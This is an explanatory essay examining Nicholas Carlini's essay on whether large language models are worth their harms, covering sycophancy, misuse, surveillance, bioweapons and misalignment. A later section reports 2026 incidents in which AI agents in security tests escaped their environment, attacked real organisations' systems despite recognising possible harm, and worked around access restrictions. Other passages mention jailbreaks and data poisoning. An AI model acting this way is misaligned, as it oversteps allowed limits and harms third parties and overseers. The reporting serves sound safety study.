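# Nicholas Carlini's essay "Are Large Language Models Worth It?"

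## Who wrote the essay, for whom, and what does it ask?

Nicholas Carlini's *Are large language models worth it?* is an essay on whether people should be building large language models, given the harm they do now and may do later. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Carlini is a computer-security researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and he published the essay on his website on 19 November 2025. His answer is "I don't know." He works on LLMs because he thinks there is a good chance they will prove very valuable, but he also thinks people in his position have a responsibility to find a better answer.

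Most of the essay lists about a dozen kinds of harm. Carlini starts with the electricity and other resources used to make the models, and with accidents. He goes on to sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), echo chambers, concentration of power and job losses. Four of his headings are kinds of misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. An attacker might have a model look for zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, or write blackmail letters based on a victim's own files. A government might use one for mass surveillance, and an untrained person might get help with a biological weapon. The list ends with misalignment, where a model consistently acts towards ends that its developers and users did not intend. Some writers count misalignment as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

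### Carlini's work and his change of employer

Carlini works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how machine-learning systems behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. A short MATS profile, *Nicholas Carlini*, describes his job as studying what bad things one could do with, or do to, language models. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2018. Most of his papers describe attacks, and he recounts several on his homepage, *Nicholas Carlini*. In 2018 he and two co-authors examined the defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them) presented at one of the field's main conferences. Most of the defences only broke the attack programs then in use, and stronger attacks succeeded. In 2021 he and ten co-authors recovered hundreds of pieces of training data, including personal information, by querying GPT-2, an early OpenAI language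 model. In a later project he bought expired web domains whose addresses still appeared in popular image datasets. This gave him control of 0.01% of each dataset, which would have let him poison the data.

He also uses the models a good deal. The programmer Simon Willison says in *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”* that Carlini had been "deeply skeptical" about the usefulness of LLMs, but by August 2024 he was writing that they made him at least 50% faster at coding. The same year he released a personal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) with about a hundred tests, many of them taken from problems he had met in his own work. So he finds the technology useful, and several of the worries in his essay depend on its being useful.

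Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018 and spent seven years at Google, during which Brain merged into DeepMind. On 5 March 2025, he announced in *Career Update* (2025) that he was leaving for Anthropic. He complained that DeepMind's leadership did not share his beliefs that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default and that scientific papers should be free of both public relations and legal hedging. He wrote that getting a paper approved had become considerably harder, and that he had kept publishing only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules. He kept the details of the dispute private.

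Carlini's other options were a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, and a university post. He preferred Anthropic for three reasons. He could influence the design of large models before their release, he thought he was better at technical work than at advising others on it, and he could leave after two months without making anyone else worse off. He had talked with Anthropic staff, from co-founders to junior researchers, for well over twenty hours. These conversations persuaded him that the company would let him publish safety work, though he admitted he had received some special treatment. When he raised the question of whether he trusted them completely, he answered "Absolutely not." He committed to staying for one year.

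Near the start of the November essay, Carlini discloses that he works at Anthropic and asks readers to keep this in mind when judging his opinions. He writes that he would not work there if he thought LLMs were "definitely net negative" for society, but that he also stands to gain financially if LLMs succeed. He adds that he currently believes he would have the moral compass to quit if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits.

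The disclosure is candid, but "definitely" sets a low bar, because a researcher whose answer is "I don't know" can keep the job and the money for as long as the doubt lasts. Carlini's exit from Google shows that he will leave an employer on principle, although the principle was freedom to publish and he left for a competitor. Other people have taken the step he describes. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (*Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development*). Carlini has stayed past his year. In June 2026 Willison passed on a report that Carlini was one of three Anthropic employees meeting the US Commerce Department during a dispute over export controls on the company's models.

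### "Machines of Ruthless Efficiency"

Carlini had one free week between the two jobs and spent it writing a 10,000-word essay, *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), which contains much of what he later told the conference. He addressed it to himself five years in the past. In 2019 he had gone to an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2 as Google's representative, to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out harmless, but Carlini now says he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone and the people at the dinner who worried about its successors had the better argument.

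In the March essay, he argues that many harms have stayed rare because they need people, who are expensive to employ and sometimes refuse. One example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors a scam email to one victim. A convincing email may take a person hours or days of research, so it pays only against rich targets, and most people have some scruples about robbing the elderly. A model does the research for a tiny fraction of the price and has no such scruples. Surveillance has also needed people to watch, and they may leak what they see or refuse to continue.

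From this he derives seven threats: automated cyberattacks, mass surveillance, the use of models for jobs beyond their abilities, job displacement, concentration of wealth, concentration of power, and serious harm by a single person with a model's help. An eighth, numbered 3.5, covers deliberate attacks on models that companies already use. He ties several of the threats to a level of model capability. Large-scale phishing needed models hardly better than those of early 2025, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment much better ones. He places extinction, which he calls "Doom", further along the same spectrum.

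He also thinks Doom is strictly less likely than the lesser harms and would certainly come after them. A system able to kill everyone would have to be very intelligent and able to act without oversight, and a world with such a system would already have seen other very bad things. He concludes that it is best to start with policies against the harms people already find plausible and extend those policies later.

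Carlini names two ways this could go wrong. Models might go from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, leaving no time to learn from the smaller disasters. Or the smaller disasters might come slowly enough to learn from, but society might still do nothing because law and politics move more slowly than the technology. He does not discuss a further gap, which is that safeguards against automated fraud do not obviously restrain a model pursuing its own goals. The claim that policies will extend from one to the other therefore needs a separate argument.

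The March essay ends with a discussion of politics, in which Carlini sorts the people who argue about AI into four factions by how worried they are and how capable they expect models to become: "AGI Maximalists", who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich; sceptics, who think it a grift; the "Secure/Responsible AI" camp, who worry about biased parole decisions and deepfakes; and the doomers. If the question is only whether AI means Doom, the first three all answer no, for different reasons, and the public hears the warning only from the doomers. He proposes instead that the sceptics and both worried camps agree on an if-then commitment, which states in advance what they will conclude or do if a given capability appears. A sceptic loses nothing by agreeing, just as Carlini, who is certain that the world is round, would happily promise to sue the government employees responsible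 for the deception if someone conclusively proved it flat.

### The talk in Montreal

Seven months later he presented the argument at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), held in Montreal from 7 to 10 October 2025. According to CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), an account by researchers at a Brown University centre on responsible technology, more than a thousand researchers attended. Carlini spoke on the third day, under the title "Are the harms and risks of LLMs worth it?" His abstract, in COLM's *Keynotes and Panel*, distinguishes immediate harms such as sycophancy, risks that seem inevitable soon, such as abuse with the help of LLMs, and the existential risks that some people expect shortly afterwards. He argues that all of them fall on "a single continuum" and that progress against any one helps against the others. He also promises research directions that academics have neglected,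 and calls for more collaboration among everyone concerned about AI.

Many in the room probably expected a different talk. In UMass AISec's *Thoughts on COLM 2025*, a researcher who was presenting work on attacks against audio models recalls that Carlini opened by acknowledging this before he turned to safety. In the essay he jokes about it. The stock example in his field is a photograph of a cat that an attacker has altered so that a classifier labels it guacamole, and he asks whether anybody cares about turning cats into guacamole. He doesn't regret his years on the subject, but he no longer thinks that problem was much to worry about.

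Carlini was speaking to people who make language models, and he told them that fixing the problem was therefore their job. He wanted them to move from capabilities research (work to make models do more, or do it better) to safety research (work to understand or reduce the harm that models do or could do). CNTR's researchers saw two communities in the hall, one concerned with long-term existential risk and the other with sociotechnical research, which studies how a technology affects people and institutions where it is used. Carlini asked both to treat each other as allies. Speaking to specialists also let him spend little time arguing that LLMs are powerful enough to deserve the worry, and he warns readers of the written version that it assumes a world view they may not share.

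The essay is longer than the talk because Carlini had fifty minutes to speak and discovered the night before that his material would take eighty. In the essay he restores some of what he cut and adds background, and he describes the text as what he said or, in many cases, wishes he had said. One restored passage discusses "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a newspaper that called for every machine to be destroyed. Carlini remarks that life a century and a half later is much better because of machines. He left this out in Montreal for fear of implying that LLMs would turn out the same way, and in the essay he warns readers against drawing that conclusion. He also added a mention of seven lawsuits against OpenAI from November, after the conference.

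### The five works he argues with

Carlini compares LLMs to a coal-fired power station to explain why he discusses everyday harms alongside extinction. Some of the station's protesters live nearby and breathe the ash, while others live far away and worry about the climate. He sees the two groups as natural allies against the counter-protesters, who want the electricity and don't care whom it harms.

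For AI, Carlini uses five recent works to represent the camps. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) try to separate AI that works from AI that does not. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna attack the industry's claims as hype. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a journalist's account of OpenAI and of how the race to build such models harms other people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill every human being. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of rapid AI progress with specific dates, and in one of its two endings humanity is wiped out in 2030. Carlini offers that ending as a detailed picture of what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. He says that he has read all of the books and disagrees with more than half of each.

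### Harms from technology that works

Carlini defines the scope of his essay with a grid from *AI Snake Oil*, a book by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. The grid sorts applications of AI by whether they work and whether they do harm. Autocomplete works and is harmless. In Carlini's retelling, a chatbot's jokes don't work, but they hurt nobody. Software meant to identify criminals from photographs of their faces is harmful because it doesn't work. Carlini discusses only the remaining quarter, harms that arise because the technology does work. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of such harm, the use of face recognition for mass surveillance.

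This limit excludes Narayanan and Kapoor's main target, predictive AI, which is software that scores defendants, job applicants and patients on what they will supposedly do next. In an MIT talk on the book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan (2025) said that the best criminal-risk tools score below 70% on a standard measure of accuracy where guessing scores 50%. The two are much more positive about generative AI, which includes LLMs, and call its progress "genuine and remarkable". Carlini's views are closer to theirs than placing them in rival camps would suggest.

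Carlini's section on accidents fits awkwardly within the limit. His example is a programmer who has an LLM write code, does not check the results, and connects the model to the company's production database. The model gets stuck and deletes the database. This is a failure of the model, and Carlini defines accidents as harm from LLMs "making mistakes". In March he had separated two threats that came from what models can do from a third, the use of models in jobs beyond their abilities, which came from their "weaknesses and limitations". Narayanan's original grid has a place for such cases in a middle band, between what works and what doesn't, for overhyped technology. Carlini leaves that band out. Murray's *How to spot real value in AI* reports Narayanan's view that products that send an AI agent to browse or shop for a user lacked the reliability people expect and were "pretty much dead on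 arrival".

One can defend Carlini's choice. The programmer in the example trusted a model with the power to delete a company's records because it usually did the job. On this reading, the harm comes from a technology that works often enough for people to stop checking it. But accidents differ from the other harms on his list in how they change as models improve. A better model makes surveillance or blackmail cheaper, and so more harmful. It also makes fewer mistakes per task, so the number of accidents depends on whether people hand over work faster than the error rate falls. Carlini expects accidents to become more common as LLMs spread through the economy, which assumes that people will hand over work faster.

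## Which present harms and misuses does the essay count, and what has happened to them since?

### Electricity, diverted research and accidents

Carlini starts with the electricity that data centres use. One gigawatt supplies about a million American homes and New York City uses about ten, so he suggests hearing "another New York" whenever a company announces a ten-gigawatt data centre. He worries about the effect on electricity prices. Most estimates he has seen put power at under 10% of a data centre's cost, so paying double the market rate would raise the owner's total costs by less than 10%, but it would double the bill of a household that had to match that rate. Companies also tend to build where power is cheap, so the people living nearby are used to low prices. He thinks better models would make this worse because their owners could afford to pay even more.

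The arithmetic shows that data-centre companies could outbid households, but not how far prices would rise. That depends on how fast utilities add power stations and lines, and on who pays for them. Many American households don't bid for power. They pay rates that a regulator has approved, and the regulator can make a very large new customer pay more of the cost of serving it. Carlini gives the 10% figure as a share of the cost of constructing a data centre, but an owner builds once and buys electricity for years, so the price of power may matter more to the owner than the figure suggests. As evidence, he says that some consumers' bills have already more than doubled, but not how many consumers, or how much of the increase came from data centres.

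Money and chips that go into LLMs are also unavailable for other work. In an example Carlini takes from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, employees at the Chinese company Baidu who were working on AI for drug discovery had to stop and give up their chips when the company was rushing to build a rival to ChatGPT. He comments, "Maybe this is fine. Maybe it's not." Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, dispute the assumption that larger AI systems are more valuable. If they are right, companies that give up other research to build larger systems will gain less than they expect.

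On accidents, Carlini quotes the linguist Emily Bender's advice never to connect a "random text generator" to anything that affects the physical world. He would not go quite that far, but he would follow it for critical systems. In his March essay, he had explained that such errors can go unnoticed because a model carries on without warning when it is failing, whereas a person given too hard a job will usually say so and then learn how to do it. He expected the damage to be spread thinly, perhaps a billion dollars across a few hundred million people.

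In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' complaints include "rogue" agents that committed computer crimes or acted deceptively against the user's intention. If a model did this consistently, Carlini would call it misalignment rather than an accident.

### Sycophancy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's system prompt that night. They began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Carlini calls the updated model the most sycophantic anyone had seen, and he credits the company with withdrawing it.

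OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

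The finished model also did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it, but a few expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impression to weigh against the good results, and it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches. The episode fits Carlini's category of harm from technology that works, because the model had become better at pleasing people and their approval helped get it released.

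Carlini used to end his account there, remarking that one could imagine this going very wrong. In the essay he goes on to discuss the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Adam died on 11 April, according to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm. That was two weeks before the April update, though a reader could easily assume it came after. The version OpenAI withdrew therefore played no part in his death, and withdrawing it could not have removed the danger his parents describe.

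Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. In the passages Carlini quotes from their complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that somebody would stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. Later it offered to help him write a suicide note. Fortune (2025) reported that the family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but let them continue because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

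OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025, six days after Carlini published. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". Insurance Journal (2025) quotes his complaint that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

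Much of this is compatible, since a chatbot could refer a boy to a crisis line a hundred times and also write the replies that his parents quote. Carlini calls the parents' evidence "pretty damning", which is hard to dispute as a judgement on those replies. The replies also support his more general point that a model which behaves safely in almost every conversation will still fail some vulnerable people once millions use it. Whether ChatGPT caused this death is a separate question for the court, though Carlini writes as if it were settled.

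The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated the case with other suits over ChatGPT. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products. The families say it is a product, and that OpenAI made it defective by choosing emotional intimacy over safety in its design.

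The eight states make a related charge. Bernard and Hendrix write that the attorneys general treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. The number of suits has grown quickly since Carlini wrote, but it is a poor measure of harm because it also depends on publicity and on how well the plaintiffs' lawyers organise.

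OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had removed the model once before, but brought it back because some paying users missed its warmth. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to the company (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, flatters people less openly. Kirgis and colleagues rated the intensity of overt praise in long ChatGPT conversations, and found that GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78 (cited in Klem and Peters, 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*).

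Klem and Peters looked for subtler forms of sycophancy. They took stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave them to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In one test they presented each quarrel twice, once from each side. They counted a model as sycophantic if it told both people they had done nothing wrong, because it could not be applying one moral standard. DeepSeek did this in 43% of cases in its consumer app and in 82.3% through its API, the interface that programmers use. Across the four chatbots and the several forms of sycophancy they measured, though, the consumer versions were generally more sycophantic than the API versions.

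Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which tested models mainly through the API, so the literature may understate how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter. The evidence linking sycophancy to actual harm is weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis by Moore and colleagues, which found that sycophantic messages were common in the chat logs of users who had suffered psychological harm. Because the researchers selected users who had been harmed, the logs cannot show how often sycophancy leads to harm.

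### Echo chambers, control of speech and jobs

Carlini fears that models could do to whole societies what sycophancy does to one person. His precedent is the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. The head of a UN fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in it. Social media companies choose which of their users' posts to amplify, whereas an LLM writes the content itself, and one model could push a single story to millions. In one respect this is the opposite of sycophancy, because a sycophantic model gives opposing camps different answers. The March essay's version, in which models produce propaganda tailored to each reader, fits the comparison better.

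The company that controls a model also controls what its users read. Carlini's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. In 2025, when users asked for its view on Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched the internet for Musk's opinion and repeated it. The developers said they had not intended this and had fixed it. Even if it was unintended, the example is worrying, because Musk's opinions reached the public without anyone deciding that they should.

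On jobs, Carlini borrows the phrase "white collar blood bath" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Carlini thinks it fairly unlikely that whole professions will disappear, but he expects LLMs to automate 90% of the work in many of them, and companies to respond by firing 90% of their staff rather than making their product 20 times better. That prediction is a guess about demand. If legal advice fell to a tenth of its price, a law firm would need fewer lawyers unless customers wanted about ten times as much advice. Carlini offers no evidence about how much demand would grow, and he later admits that he doesn't know how to think about economics.

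Carlini answers two objections. The first is that companies will keep hiring juniors because there is no other way to get senior engineers. He replies that companies care about the next quarter's profits. The second is that displaced workers will find new jobs, as they did after the industrial revolution. He is unsure they will, but he thinks the short-term effects could be catastrophic even if they do.

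### Finding software flaws

Someone who wanted to break into a piece of software used to have to pay an expensive expert to find a zero-day, run a simple automated tool that catches easy bugs, or reuse a flaw someone else had found. Carlini argues that LLMs are closing the gap between the tool and the expert. He cites CyberGym, a benchmark from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley that tests whether models can identify known flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model scored around 13% when the group wrote its paper. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 66% with thirty tries at each program.

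Carlini is right that counting the best of thirty tries is a valid way to measure the danger of an attack. The attacker can easily tell whether an attack has worked, so the twenty-nine failures cost only the money spent running the model. The same count would be unfair in many other tests. If a model drafts thirty contracts and one is sound, a lawyer still has to read them all to find it.

It is less useful for measuring progress. If the 13% came from one try at each program, all the programs were equally hard, and the tries were independent, the older model's chance of at least one success in thirty tries would be 1 − 0.87^30, or about 98%, compared with Sonnet 4.5's 66%. Under the same assumptions, a score of 66% in thirty tries implies a success rate of only about 3.5% per try, which would make the newer model much worse than the older one on a single try.

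That is hardly believable, so the assumptions must be wrong. Programs differ in difficulty, and a model that has failed on one twenty times will probably fail on it again. Extra tries help mostly with programs on which the model succeeds now and then. The rise from 13% to 66% therefore reflects both a better model and a more generous test, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

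The software flaws in CyberGym were also already known. Carlini expected models to find and exploit new ones "soon", and within months they were at least finding them. Willison collected accounts from people who maintain widely used free software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, of the Linux kernel, said that his project used to get AI-written security reports that were obviously wrong and "kind of funny", but that the reports had suddenly become good a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, described a flood of reports, "many of them really good", that took up hours of his day. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote a post called "Vulnerability Research Is Cooked" after a podcast conversation with Carlini.

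These reports went to people who could repair the flaws, so they are evidence that language models can find flaws more than evidence of harm. But an attacker can use the same search and may need only one unfixed flaw, while a maintainer has to check every plausible report and fix every real flaw.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which restricted its model Claude Mythos to security researchers so that defenders could get to work first. This approach depends partly on the model's safeguards. In June 2026, a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) led to action by the US government. Willison (2026) then wondered whether Anthropic had ever solved a class of attacks described in a 2023 paper that Carlini co-wrote. Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially "narrow" and said that nobody had found a universal one against Mythos.

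### Blackmail and surveillance

Criminals who break into a computer have usually made money by encrypting the victim's files and selling the key. Carlini expects them to have an LLM search the files for secrets instead, such as an affair or a lie on a résumé, and write a blackmail letter based on what it finds (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thinks everyone very likely has a secret of this kind. Backups, which protect victims against encryption, would not prevent exposure. Carlini says recent malware has already begun to use this kind of blackmail, though he does not say how common it is.

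Carlini returns to the point he made in March about the cost of using people for surveillance. He says a model can read whatever a human analyst would read and write the summary reports. He also quotes Larry Ellison of Oracle, which invests in AI data centres, as saying that citizens under constant watch "will be on their best behavior".

Carlini makes the case more fully in the March essay. He predicts that governments will defend such systems by pointing out that no human has looked at anybody's data. He does not expect errors to stop them, and asks whether people in power would care about one wrong accusation in a few thousand. He also thinks that cheap monitoring would change what the law means in practice. Nearly everyone breaks small laws, by speeding or driving with a broken tail light, and gets away with it because a police officer has to be there and decide that it is worth the time.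 If a model watches everyone, a government can enforce any law against anyone it likes.

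## How does the essay weigh dangers and benefits that have not yet arrived?

### Biological weapons

Two of the dangers on Carlini's list were still speculative when he wrote: biological weapons made with a model's help, and misalignment.

Carlini has heard that a specialist in biology could probably already make a virus able to cause a pandemic. Society relies on anyone with enough training to do this having also been taught why nobody should. An LLM that could explain every step would let someone who wanted to cause havoc, and who could get into a laboratory, make such a virus without that education.

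Training has never been a perfect safeguard. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had posted the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. But Carlini's argument depends only on such people being rare, and years of study probably deter many would-be murderers even if the training doesn't change their intentions. His weaker assumption is that knowing the steps is enough. Laboratory work takes practice, so a novice with perfect instructions might still fail, and Carlini cites no experiment on how much a model would help a novice.

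Carlini is generally averse to thinking of software as a weapon. Nobody blames a debugger, a program for finding faults in other programs, when somebody uses it to develop an attack, and he would never restrict access to debuggers or hammers. But he doesn't think just anyone should be allowed to enrich uranium in a garage, even though uranium is also just a tool, because it makes much more harm possible. LLMs feel like tools to him for now, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to say he would never class them with weapons.

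The scale leaves out that a company running a model on its own computers can refuse one use and allow the rest, which isn't possible with a hammer or uranium. Carlini mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI already run classifiers, programs that look for attempts to get this kind of biological help, on most or all of their traffic. A company can no longer refuse particular uses once it publishes a model for anyone to download.

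### Misalignment

A misaligned model could cause harm without a malicious user. Carlini says such a model "wants" to cause harm, with quotation marks because he thinks an LLM is mathematics and statistics and doesn't really want anything. He compares it to Stockfish, the best chess program, which doesn't want to win either. But from any position it makes moves that bring a win closer, so it is useful to describe it as if it did. An LLM could push towards some harmful outcome with the same consistency, which for Carlini is what separates misalignment from an accident.

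Carlini mostly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he finds the *AI 2027* scenario coherent but quite unlikely. He says there are reasonable arguments against the book, but he doesn't give any. He concedes that a machine better than people in every domain might cause existential harm. He doesn't say whether he disagrees with the book because he thinks this harm is possible but not certain, or because he doubts that anyone will build such a machine.

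Carlini is much clearer about one bad reply, that it all sounds like science fiction. He says people would probably have said the same five or ten years ago of the LLMs they now use. He also mentions an old article on the impossibility of nuclear weapons. His two dates for it, roughly 100 years ago and a couple of years before the first bomb, cannot both be right, but experts have dismissed things that then happened. They have also dismissed plenty of things that never happened, so how strange a prediction sounds is poor evidence either way. Carlini asks people who expect no catastrophe to give scientific reasons.

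### What AI agents did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 make Carlini's line between accident and misalignment harder to draw. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet connection, but they had one by mistake and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they met was part of the exercise.

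Six weeks later, Anthropic revised its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident and said that the company should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had re-run one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its attack, after editing the record to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the assigned one, and no attempt to evade oversight.

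The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a similar incident in its own tests but reports that no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

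These cases began with a human error, a connection that should not have been there, so they resemble accidents in that respect, but the behaviour was also fairly consistent. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, although Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts real behaviour. Carlini's definition of misalignment does not obviously cover a model that consistently disregards harm while doing the job it was given. His chess program example fits better, because Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces when that helps it win, without any hostility toward them.

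None of this comes near the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Most of what companies have disclosed is milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for instance, describes models that worked around access restrictions or submitted a form on a real website, with minimal effects. But the incidents do undermine the hope that people can tell from a model's own account of its beliefs which kind of failure has occurred.

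### Two futures

Carlini thinks the importance of the speculative dangers depends on how good the models become. He describes two futures and finds both plausible. In one, LLMs stop improving much within a year or so and gain only slightly higher test scores. He would then advise researchers to ignore the far-out risks, because the models of 2025 posed no existential risk. In the other, LLMs can do any task a person can within two years, including nursing, construction work and Nobel-winning research, and the long-term risks deserve much more attention. He also thinks a danger twenty years away deserves some work now, because people will eventually have to face it.

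Carlini had set out the case at length in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), posted the week before he joined Anthropic. He expected the truth to fall between the extremes and asked readers to keep "wide margins of error". His model for rapid growth is the computer chip, since engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. His model for a plateau is NASA, because progress that depends on ever more funding ends when the funding does. NASA's share of the US budget rose about fortyfold in its first seven years, then halved within five more, and no one has walked on the Moon since 1972.

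In the post, Carlini also says he would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody showed within a year or two how to train new models on the outputs of current ones. He would see diminishing returns from larger models, or investors losing patience, as signs of a plateau. Of the proposed limits on LLMs that he listed, he thought only the inability to produce new knowledge might still hold.

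### The GPQA example

In the November essay, Carlini looks for evidence in GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The best models scored 55% when its creators presented it in 2024, and 92% a year later. The error rate therefore fell from 45% to 8%, a factor of about 5.6, which he rounds to six. Accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.7, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the error rate is a better measure of progress near that limit. A model guessing at random among the four options would get about a quarter right, but correcting for this divides both error rates by 0.75 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

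Carlini doubts that the test measures what people think it does. Many cite it as proof of general "graduate-level" ability, though it covers only three sciences, and only in English. His main objection is that the questions were written to be hard for people, and what is hard for a person may be easy for an LLM, or the reverse. He still thinks the change in scores over time is informative, and he notes that scores on other benchmarks have risen just as fast.

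Carlini gives skilled non-experts' score on GPQA as 28%, but it was 34% according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). They spent more than half an hour on each question and had free use of the web. Experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes recognised afterwards. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, but Carlini's 55% refers to the later conference, when newer models were available. He leaves out the experts' score, which would have strengthened his case, since 92% is well above it. The comparison is rough, however, because developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly. The experts' 65% on the full set is therefore too low for a direct comparison.

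Models might also have seen the questions in training. *VeRA* (2026) generated 871 altered versions of the Diamond questions and tested 16 models on them. The models averaged 79.4% on the altered versions and 79.3% on the originals. These similar scores slightly ease the concern about memorisation, but language models checked the new answers, and the paper declines to use the result as a test of whether models had seen the questions before. The result also doesn't address Carlini's main objection, because the altered questions have the same format.

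By 2026 GPQA could measure little further improvement. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page gives a top score of 95.45%, or nine wrong answers in 198, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". It also describes a test that supports Carlini's point about human difficulty. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave the models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part was first used. People could probably do this in well under half an hour, but the best models scored around 40%.

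### Which future the past year supports

Models kept improving in the year after Carlini published. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results can be checked. Epoch AI also reports that by May, Claude Mythos had scored 80% on a test of keeping track of a lot of data at once, where earlier scores had been below 40%.

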